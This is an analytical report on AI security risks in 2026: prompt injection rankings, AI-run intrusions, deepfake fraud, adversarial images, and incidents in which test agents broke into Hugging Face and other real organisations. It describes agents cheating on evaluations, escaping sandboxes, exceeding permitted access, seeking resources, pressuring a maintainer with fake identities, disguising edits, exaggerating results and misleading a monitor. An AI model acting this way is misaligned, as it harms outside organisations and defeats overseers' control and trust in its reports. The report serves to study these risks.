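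The 2026 edition is the first to use incident data. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the method, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. A vote by practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. If both scores ran from 0 to 1, a risk with the top vote and no incidents would score 0.75, and a rival with the worst incident record would need a vote score above 0.67 to overtake it.

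OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database. This is possible, but the count can't confirm it. The count would also be low if few criminals had tried prompt injection, or if databases listed attacks by their result, such as a leak of confidential data, rather than as prompt injection.

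The field evidence more strongly suggests that there are few serious attackers. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were trying to steal data. Good defences inside companies can't remove injections from other people's websites, though they could discourage criminals from writing them. A proper test of the defences' effect would need to count blocked attempts or compare losses at companies with strong and weak defences.

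OWASP's list is therefore misleading about prompt injection if it is read as a ranking of how often harm occurs. Ranking prompt injection first is easier to defend as advice on what to design for, because the weakness exists wherever a model reads text from outsiders, it has no complete fix, and the possible harm grows as companies give agents more access. OWASP's practical advice to developers, which doesn't depend on the exact ranking, is to assume that someone will eventually fool the model and to limit what it can then do.

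Excessive agency, the risk that a model has more permissions or independence than its job needs, rose from sixth to third. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), the announcement of the list, quotes Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, who notes that expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. Tightening permissions protects an organisation against both prompt injection and ordinary mistakes by the model, so it has some benefit even if injection attacks never become widespread. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident record, the reverse of prompt injection, and ended up seventh.

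### Intrusions run largely by AI

In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a forecast of how people might misuse AI in roughly the next five years. They mainly argued that if AI could do some of the skilled labour that hacking requires, more people could attack, they could attack more often, and targets that had not been worth the effort would become worthwhile. They also expected attacks to become harder to trace. At the time, no AI system could carry out an intrusion by itself.

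The first widely publicised case came seven years later. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude, Anthropic's model, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. They got Claude to help by posing as a security firm running authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, including looking for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting stolen data, while people made a few important decisions in each intrusion.

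Many security specialists doubted this account. Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that let other companies check whether they had seen the same attackers. The attackers' tools were mostly ordinary open-source programs. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, questioned why attackers could get so much out of models that often frustrated everyone else. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to encourage regulation of its competitors. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which had at first claimed thousands of requests per second.

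The report supported some of the scepticism by acknowledging that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented login details that didn't work. But these doubts were mainly about how much the AI had done and how well, and they did not disprove the intrusions. The 80 to 90% figure depended on the judgement of one company, which also sold the model.

Evidence from 2026 makes it much harder to dismiss the claim that attackers are using AI. In May, Google said it had found an attacker with a "zero-day" exploit, which uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and that it believed the exploit was developed with AI. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* adds that the attacker had planned to use the exploit widely and that Google's discovery may have prevented this. The full report, by Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026), described attackers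 moving from early experiments with AI to "industrial-scale" use.

Google's investigators then traced a campaign in which AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built the agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* reports that the agents fixed their own technical problems without an operator.

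In September, Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Shao (2026) reported in *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* that suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The attackers extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours. When one method failed, they told Claude to keep trying others.

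None of these intrusions needed a new technique, according to Riley. The attackers relied on stolen passwords and on devices missing security updates. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations were undergraduates. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier, and that an attack's sophistication no longer helps investigators identify who is behind it. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* summarises the change as "cheaper attacks, not new ones". Brundage and his co-authors had forecast something close to this.

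Google reported in November 2026 what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI carried out from beginning to end. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system compared the code of popular programs before and after each security update, inferred which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an exploit and used it on organisations that had not yet installed the update. Stolen data pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. "Fully automated" means that nobody intervened during the intrusion. People still set the system up, and its configuration file contained instructions on where to enter access keys.

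Google's reports address part of the criticism from 2025, because Google competes with Anthropic and its Mandiant unit investigates breaches from the victims' side. But both companies sell AI and security products, and neither knows how common these attacks are. AI carried out or directed the attack in most of the operations in Anthropic's September report, according to CyberScoop, but the report covers only people whom Anthropic caught misusing its own models. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told journalists that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity" (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). That is an informed assumption, and it covers even attackers who only use AI to translate an email.

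Several unconnected groups have carried out AI-run intrusions within a year. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, also finds that AI misuse incidents have risen steeply, with cyberattacks among the main examples. It is still uncertain what share of all intrusions depend on AI, and how much damage would have occurred without it.

### Cloned voices and faces

The 2018 forecast also included criminals using artificial speech to impersonate people. The first well-known case came just over a year later, in March 2019, when the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to an account in Hungary because a caller sounded like his boss at the German parent company. He recognised the accent and manner of speaking. He became suspicious when the callers tried again and one call came from an Austrian number. The story came from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, and no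 recording became public, so outsiders could not check whether the voice came from software or a good mimic.

A much larger case followed in early 2024. An employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, supposedly from the chief financial officer in London, and suspected a scam. He dropped his doubts after a video call in which he saw and heard several colleagues, all of them fake. He made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, about $25 million. Police believed that the criminals had prepared the videos from public recordings, and the fake colleagues hardly interacted with him. The videos made an existing fraud, the urgent payment request from a superior, more believable without having to sustain a real conversation.

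By then the authorities were treating this as a current problem. In November 2024, FinCEN, the US agency that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, warned that reports about deepfakes (convincing fake audio, images or video) had started to increase in 2023. In May 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were sending AI-generated voice messages that imitated senior US officials.

Official loss figures don't separate fraud that used cloned voices from other fraud. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI for 2024. About $2.8 billion of this came from business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. This kind of fraud includes both the Arup case and forged invoices that involve no AI. Victims who report a cloned voice may have no recording and no way to tell whether it was cloned. The totals therefore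 don't measure how much AI has added to losses, and banks may be reporting more cases partly because their staff have learned what to look for.

Criminals also still use real people where that is easier. Anthropic's September report describes a China-based app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, and writing their messages without AI would have required a large staff. Shao reports that when users wanted a live video call, the studio paid gig workers to appear.

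Voice and face fraud is an established crime that banks and police have procedures for, although its scale is unknown. One useful, old defence is for an employee to end the call and ring the manager back on a known number, which works whether or not the voice was artificial.

### Images that fool classifiers

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, mislabel an image by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. The following year, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published a famous example in which a classifier correctly identified a panda but, after an invisible change to the image, called it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

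A simplified classifier shows why this is possible. Suppose it multiplies each pixel value *xᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ* and adds up the results to get a score. An attacker who changes every value by a tiny amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, gets:

new score = Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + ε Σ |*wᵢ*|

Each change is too small to see, but all of them push the score in the same direction. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the total shift can be large. Real classifiers are more complicated, and the attacker calculates which way to change each pixel from the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in the input. To do this, the attacker needs access to the model, a similar model to practise on, or many test queries.

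Researchers went on to publish thousands of papers on such attacks and defences against them. They also tried the attacks on physical objects. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed that a few stickers on a stop sign could make a classifier mistake it for a speed limit sign. This led to years of worry about sabotaged self-driving cars. But someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can simply remove the stop sign, which would also fool human drivers.

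In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues compared the research with what security companies were seeing, and found that attackers used simple tactics against machine learning systems. One case study looked at a commercial detector that used appearance to recognise phishing pages, which are fake login pages that imitate a known company. The criminals had tried to avoid detection with measures such as blurring or cropping logos, which required no knowledge of the model. Security teams had accordingly given little priority to defending against changes computed to fool a model, and on this evidence their decision was reasonable.

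Criminals have also deceived face recognition systems. Researchers had already shown that specially printed glasses could confuse these systems when, in 2021, Chinese prosecutors described two criminals who had fooled a government identity check without such glasses. The pair bought photographs of other people's faces, used an app to make the faces blink and nod, and issued false tax invoices worth about 500 million yuan.

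More recent evidence supports this. The scammers Unit 42 caught in December 2025 wanted to get a prohibited advertisement past an AI reviewer, a motive researchers had long imagined, and they chose written instructions to do it. Their methods were simple even for prompt injection. In 85% of the cases Unit 42 collected, the author relied on persuasion, such as claiming special authority. According to Invicti, OWASP's warning about images concerns instructions hidden inside them for a language model to read. This is prompt injection, a different attack from a calculated change to an image's pixels.

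Artists are the most visible users of calculated image changes. Glaze and Nightshade, free tools from the University of Chicago, subtly alter a picture to interfere with AI models trained on it. Artists have few other ways to stop a company from copying their style, and the software does the calculation for them. Criminals could be using similar methods undetected, since the changes are designed to be hard to see. But documented crimes that depended on such changes are hard to find, and after more than ten years of research, this threat has not clearly gone beyond demonstrations on real products.

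### The attacker's cheapest option

Image perturbation was held back because it offered little to attackers who already had other ways to reach the same goal, even though the laboratory evidence for it was stronger and much older than the evidence that AI could run an intrusion. AI agents replaced skilled labour that hackers would otherwise have had to find and pay for. Voice cloning let a fraudster imitate a particular manager without a talent for mimicry. A prompt injection takes only a few sentences of ordinary language. Calculating an image perturbation required extra expertise, and cropping a logo often achieved the same result.

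Some invented figures illustrate this disadvantage. A scammer wants to get advertisements past an image checker. Cropping the logo costs $5 an attempt and works 30% of the time, so each accepted advertisement costs about $17. For $2,000, a specialist can build a tool that calculates how to alter the image. Each attempt then costs $1 and works 80% of the time, or $1.25 per accepted advertisement. The tool pays for itself only after about 130 accepted advertisements, and only if the company doesn't change its checker before then.

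If an AI agent could build the same tool for $50, it would pay for itself after four advertisements, even without any new discovery about images. Google applies similar reasoning to prompt injection. Attackers once considered it exotic and difficult, and a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. Agents can now do more once hijacked, and automation has made attacks cheaper to prepare, so Google expects more attempts and more sophisticated ones.

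## Have AI agents that exceed their limits become an observed problem?

During tests by AI companies in 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of several organisations that nobody had told them to attack. These were incidents, not just precursors, because the tests did not stay contained. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and the agents were trying to complete hacking exercises. Researchers had warned of such behaviour up to 18 years earlier, although some of their warnings went much further than anything the agents did.

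### Seeking resources and gaming the score

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to behave alike in some ways, whatever their goals. Money, computing power and information are useful for almost any goal, so a system that picks whichever action best serves its goal will try to get more of them unless its designers prevent this. It will also resist attempts to switch it off, because it can't reach its goal once it is off. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would try to break into other machines in order to win at chess, even though nobody had programmed it to do so.

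Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined Omohundro's argument alongside four other well-known predictions. They turned each prediction into a claim that events could prove wrong, and looked for unstated assumptions. They found Omohundro's argument useful as a simplified, ideal model of an AI system, though a real system may not pursue one goal so consistently. They also judged it much better as a warning of what could happen than as a statement of what must happen. A single case is enough to confirm such a warning, but it is very weak evidence that the outcome is inevitable.

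*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, discussed a more ordinary problem, reward hacking. Developers train many AI systems by giving them a numerical reward for good results, but the reward only approximates what the developers want. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess could close its eyes instead of cleaning. The same year, OpenAI described an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

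Reward hacking requires only a flawed score and a system that is good at raising it. Unlike the systems in Omohundro's argument, this system doesn't need a lasting goal or the ability to plan far ahead. Reward hacking is harmless in a boat race, but it becomes dangerous when the agent can hack computers and the answers to its test may be on somebody else's server.

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

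OpenAI measures the hacking ability of its models with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit software flaws. In July 2026 it was running this test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not plan to release. The agents worked in a sandbox, an environment that OpenAI had tried to isolate from the internet. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had left out the safeguards included in the versions its customers use.

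Some agents got out of the sandbox and went looking for solutions. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of other internal data. The research model was responsible for most of this. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

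The known damage was small compared with what such access would allow. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reported that Hugging Face had found no evidence of changes to its public models or software. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected. But the agents also got into OpenAI's internal network, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

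Hugging Face detected the intruder on its own and announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July OpenAI was alerted to unusual activity in its own internal systems. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

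The agents were trying to cheat on a test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating, but they had read online that the test checks how a model found its answer, so they kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that OpenAI's own version of the test did not include this check, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

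### What OpenAI staff had already noticed

The trouble had started at least two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in a shared internal service asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, and they came to use the service as a message board, which OpenAI had not intended. Staff came across signs of this three times before the break-in.

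| Date | What staff saw | What they concluded and did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission | The company did not yet understand what this meant for containment |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool picked up scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
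| 5 July | After the shared service failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it | They took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and closed the known weakness; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |

By 8 July the agents were on the internet again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face.

The alert of 27 June was a missed warning, since it was credible and the run continued. Responders did act on the 5 July alert, but they treated the problem as compromised software, which they repaired before restarting the tests. The agents still had unsolvable tasks and a reason to look for answers elsewhere. The leaders of the July response didn't know about the message board, even though one team had seen it in May and another had described it in June.

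OpenAI accepts that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. It's hard to say how poor the decision of 27 June was without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. It's easier to criticise OpenAI for not monitoring the ExploitGym tests with software it already had, which reads its models' written reasoning and looks for misbehaviour. When OpenAI later ran the current version on the records, it found that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

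### OpenAI's new rules and the inquiries

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that relies on rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI then made monitoring of written reasoning compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in this kind of training or in a test. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Had this trigger been set before 27 June, staff would have needed a reason to continue the run rather than a reason to stop it, but only if OpenAI had graded the behaviour as severe enough. OpenAI is also changing its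 training to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena in late August. California opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by early October, when the Federal Trade Commission was also looking into OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Delaware then opened its own investigation (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*), a year after it approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company.

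### Four cases at Anthropic

Prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began on 23 July to review 141,006 past test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, which made up three incidents, Claude had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

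The tests came from an outside company, Irregular. Each asked Claude to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did. Three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, and reached several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real but carried on.
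- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and the package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details from it to get further into that company's systems. While trying to register with the library, Claude had also looked for money to pay for a phone number.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after it concluded that the company was real.

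In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic was also cautiously optimistic because the newest model was the one that stopped.

In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of this and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It reran the Mythos 5 case from various points and added clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but it still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that Claude had interpreted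 the evidence in whatever way let it continue. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it kept attacking in most reruns.

Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a clearer prompt might have helped in that case. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs of a simulated exercise, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so their behaviour on real systems could be better or worse.

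Anthropic had also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it found in August in records that its first search had not covered. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

### The UK government's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem the same month. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all runs within an hour.

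AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, while IST's analysis gives a total of 17. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

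AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access to download tools, so they did not escape from anything. It had also not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But AISI notes that the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

The test is better classed as a precursor than as an incident, because it caused no known harm and AISI did not report a break-in. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the agent failed only because an alert person stopped it.

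Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs in AISI's test, or 21%. In Anthropic's original review, the figure was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The rates differ by a factor of nearly 5,000, mostly because every agent in AISI's test had open internet access and a hard task, while Anthropic's review included every run in which a model could have got online. Neither figure estimates how often agents exceed their limits in ordinary use.

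AISI researchers then repeated the exercise in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced behaviour. A model's statement that it is only in a test is therefore weak justification for what it does there.

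### How much do the test conditions explain?

No person directed any of these attacks. At least six models from two companies were involved, and Axios reports that Meta has since disclosed a similar case. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes the Hugging Face break-in as "a shift from theory to reality". The main reasons to be more cautious about that conclusion are that the testers had reduced the safeguards, some tests were faulty, and the agents had narrow aims.

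The missing safeguards matter a great deal for anyone who uses these products. OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get, and found that this setup could reduce attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. Both companies ran these checks after they knew what to look for, so the results may overstate how well the safeguards work. One of Anthropic's newer monitors also failed on the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

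The comparison is less reassuring for developers, who test their most capable models before release and without the usual safeguards to find out what the models can do. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal". If so, the conditions for another incident were common in the industry. OpenAI also expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar ability soon, and anyone who runs an open-source model can leave the safeguards off.

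Faulty tests are a good explanation for how Claude reached the internet, but a weaker one for what it did there. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out that all four of Anthropic's cases came from one outside partner, and calls them a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. Anthropic's reruns count against this, because Mythos 5 continued even when the researchers had made its real situation clearer. The explanation also doesn't fit the cases outside Anthropic, since OpenAI's agents broke out of a sandbox that OpenAI believed was closed, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access.

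There is little dispute about the third point. IST, Anthropic and AISI all describe agents that were trying to complete their tasks. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the OpenAI agent had "not gone rogue", because it did what its testers had asked, but cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, considers "rogue" a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, even without malicious goals. They disagree more about the word than about the facts, and Hugging Face was broken into regardless of the motive.

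The motive does matter for predicting how agents will behave in future. If agents attack outsiders because they can't solve a task, developers can reduce the problem by removing impossible tasks, stating the limits clearly and rewarding agents for stopping safely. An agent with a lasting aim of its own would be harder to deal with, since it would have a reason to behave well in tests and wait to pursue that aim. There are a few signs of concealment, including the edited activity in AISI's test. OpenAI also found that its models sometimes tampered with their own outputs to mislead automated graders, but it found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers.

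The 2016 paper explains these incidents better than Omohundro's argument does. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had rewarded it. Anthropic directly tested the connection between cheating in training and these incidents, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Before this training, the model did not misbehave to the same degree.

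The incidents partly support Omohundro's prediction that AI systems would seek resources to serve unrelated goals. Mythos 5 looked for money because it needed a phone number, and some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might help the group. But other OpenAI agents read the message board, judged the activity unethical and refused to join in. Staff at OpenAI and AISI were also able to end the runs when they decided to, which would have been harder with Omohundro's chess robot. The incidents therefore fit the reading that Armstrong and his colleagues preferred, in which the prediction is a warning of what can happen.

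### Level 2 of a warning scale

IST had been preparing for such events. In 2025 it ran two exercises in which participants responded to a loss of control at an AI company. The exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. IST also published a scale of warning levels, from Level 0, where AI systems operate normally, to Level 5, where the mechanisms that control them are fundamentally compromised.

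On the scale, an indicator is a type of behaviour that would be worrying if observed, such as deception or acquiring resources without permission, and an indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. Events reach Level 2 when they move from a test environment to a production environment (systems in real use) and several indications point to the same indicator. On 6 August, IST decided that the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases met both conditions, with unauthorised resource acquisition as the shared indicator.

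The second condition is easy to accept, but whether the first is met depends on whose production environment counts. Hugging Face's systems were in real use, but the AI models were still being tested, and no company had released them in that configuration. IST argues that the behaviour appeared in deployment as well as in testing, but this is true only of the victims' systems. Someone who applies the first condition to the AI model could reasonably place the incidents lower.

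IST considers the AISI case the most worrying, although it did the least harm, because the agent combined deception and manipulation with technical skill. That makes sense for a scale that measures loss of control, but a scale of damage would put the Hugging Face case first. The levels are only a ranking, so Level 2 doesn't mean AI is two-fifths of the way to Level 5.

### "None observed"

Seven months before the break-in at Hugging Face, El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, divided AI risks into two levels of his own. Level 1 contains observable risks, such as job losses, biased output and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. Level 2 contains speculative ones. It includes "superintelligence misalignment", in which an AI far more capable than people pursues goals that conflict with theirs, and the entry for its current impact is "None observed". (His Level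 2 has nothing to do with IST's.)

That entry is still correct. The agents of 2026 were not superintelligent, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in the cases it examined. The incidents are also unrelated to the other speculative risk in the table, AI systems that repeatedly redesign themselves to become more capable.

Later events have weakened other parts of El Louadi's argument. He wrote that the record contained no autonomous agency and that current models lacked the properties that would make the catastrophic scenarios plausible. By July, agents had planned and carried out a break-in lasting several days, dividing the work among themselves and continuing without human instructions. Such autonomy is one of the properties those scenarios require. He also correctly classed ordinary alignment difficulties as observable risks, and considered them highly tractable because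 standard techniques had sharply reduced failures every year. The lower rates for Anthropic's newer models give his optimism some support, but Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed how serious the problem was in Mythos 5.

El Louadi also argued that decades without any sign of the speculative risks should make people more sceptical. By the same logic, the incidents should make them somewhat less so, and an invented example shows by how much. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the view that current methods will eventually produce AI systems with dangerous goals of their own. If that view is right, incidents like those of 2026 had a 90% chance of happening by now. If it is wrong, they still had a 60% chance, because agents that are merely too persistent would cause them as well. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives:

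(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.14

The estimate rises from 10% to 14%. The shift is small because the incidents were fairly likely under both views. Someone who had given them a 10% chance without such goals, instead of 60%, would have to raise the estimate to 50%. Much of the disagreement about what the incidents mean therefore comes from differing views of how likely they were without such goals.

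After July, Anthropic asked outside testers to seal their test environments by default, check that every task has a solution, and monitor agents as they work. These precautions protect outsiders from an agent that is cheating on a test, and most would also be useful against one with wider aims. The measures that followed the incidents therefore don't fit El Louadi's practical objection well. He argued that attention to speculative risks takes effort away from present harms, because nobody can design rules for an entity that does not exist.

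## How often does a feared risk materialise?

People remember ransomware and the hole in the ozone layer because harm followed the warnings, so these cases can't show how often feared risks materialise. Estimating that rate requires a list of risks drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes.

Software security has records that show roughly how often a feared risk materialises. Attackers use between about 0.2% and 6% of the flaws that researchers publish, depending on the count. A review of 88 alleged false alarms in regulation and a comparison of imagined with recorded AI harms also correct some common assumptions, but neither gives a base rate for AI risks.

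### Attackers ignore most software flaws

When researchers find a flaw in a program, they or the program's maker usually enter it in a public catalogue, where it gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Each entry is a dated warning that someone could attack a particular program through that flaw. Some entries appear only after an attack, but most appear before anyone knows whether attackers will exploit the flaw.

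The largest count is *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a 2024 study by the security research firm Cyentia and FIRST, an association of incident response teams. It covered 237,687 published flaws and more than 8.6 million observations of attackers' activity. Attackers were seen exploiting about 6% of the flaws. Half of the exploited flaws turned up at no more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% reached more than one organisation in ten. This last group is less than 0.3% of all the published flaws, or at most about 700.

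AI tools now find flaws in large numbers, and many people feared that this would lead to more attacks. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, looked for evidence of this. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) identified 1,061 published flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all flaws. VulnCheck concluded that attackers were no more likely to use flaws found by AI than other flaws.

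The two rates don't measure the same thing, however. To get 1.4%, VulnCheck took the 495 flaws that attackers were first seen using in the first half of 2026, whatever their age, and divided by the number of flaws published in those six months. Of the 495, 148 had been public for more than a year. The other 347 are about 1% of the roughly 35,000 new flaws, and some of them were published in 2025, so the rate for new flaws alone is below 1%. The flaws found by AI were mostly recent, so it is fairer to compare their 1.3% with this lower rate. The difference could still be chance, because with only 14 cases, the true rate for flaws found by AI could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.2%.

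### What happened to Anthropic's 23,000 findings?

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find software flaws with its Claude models, and warned that attackers could use the same ability to hijack systems or steal data. In May it reported 23,019 findings. By the end of June, VulnCheck could trace 126 of them to published flaws, and attackers had exploited one of those flaws.

One exploited flaw in 23,019 findings is a poor basis for estimating how often flaws are exploited, because most of the findings were still private. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that fewer than a tenth had reached the people who maintain the software by September, since humans had to check each one first. Attackers can't learn about a flaw from an unsent report, though they may discover it themselves.

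Some findings were also not security flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Claude also tended to overrate severity. It rated 91.5% of the findings for which Garrity could compare ratings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

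The rate is better calculated from published flaws. Attackers had used one of 126, or 0.8%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) updated the count in November to 442 published flaws, of which attackers had used two, or 0.45%. Anthropic's own list had grown to 37,966 findings, with only 217 marked as fixed.

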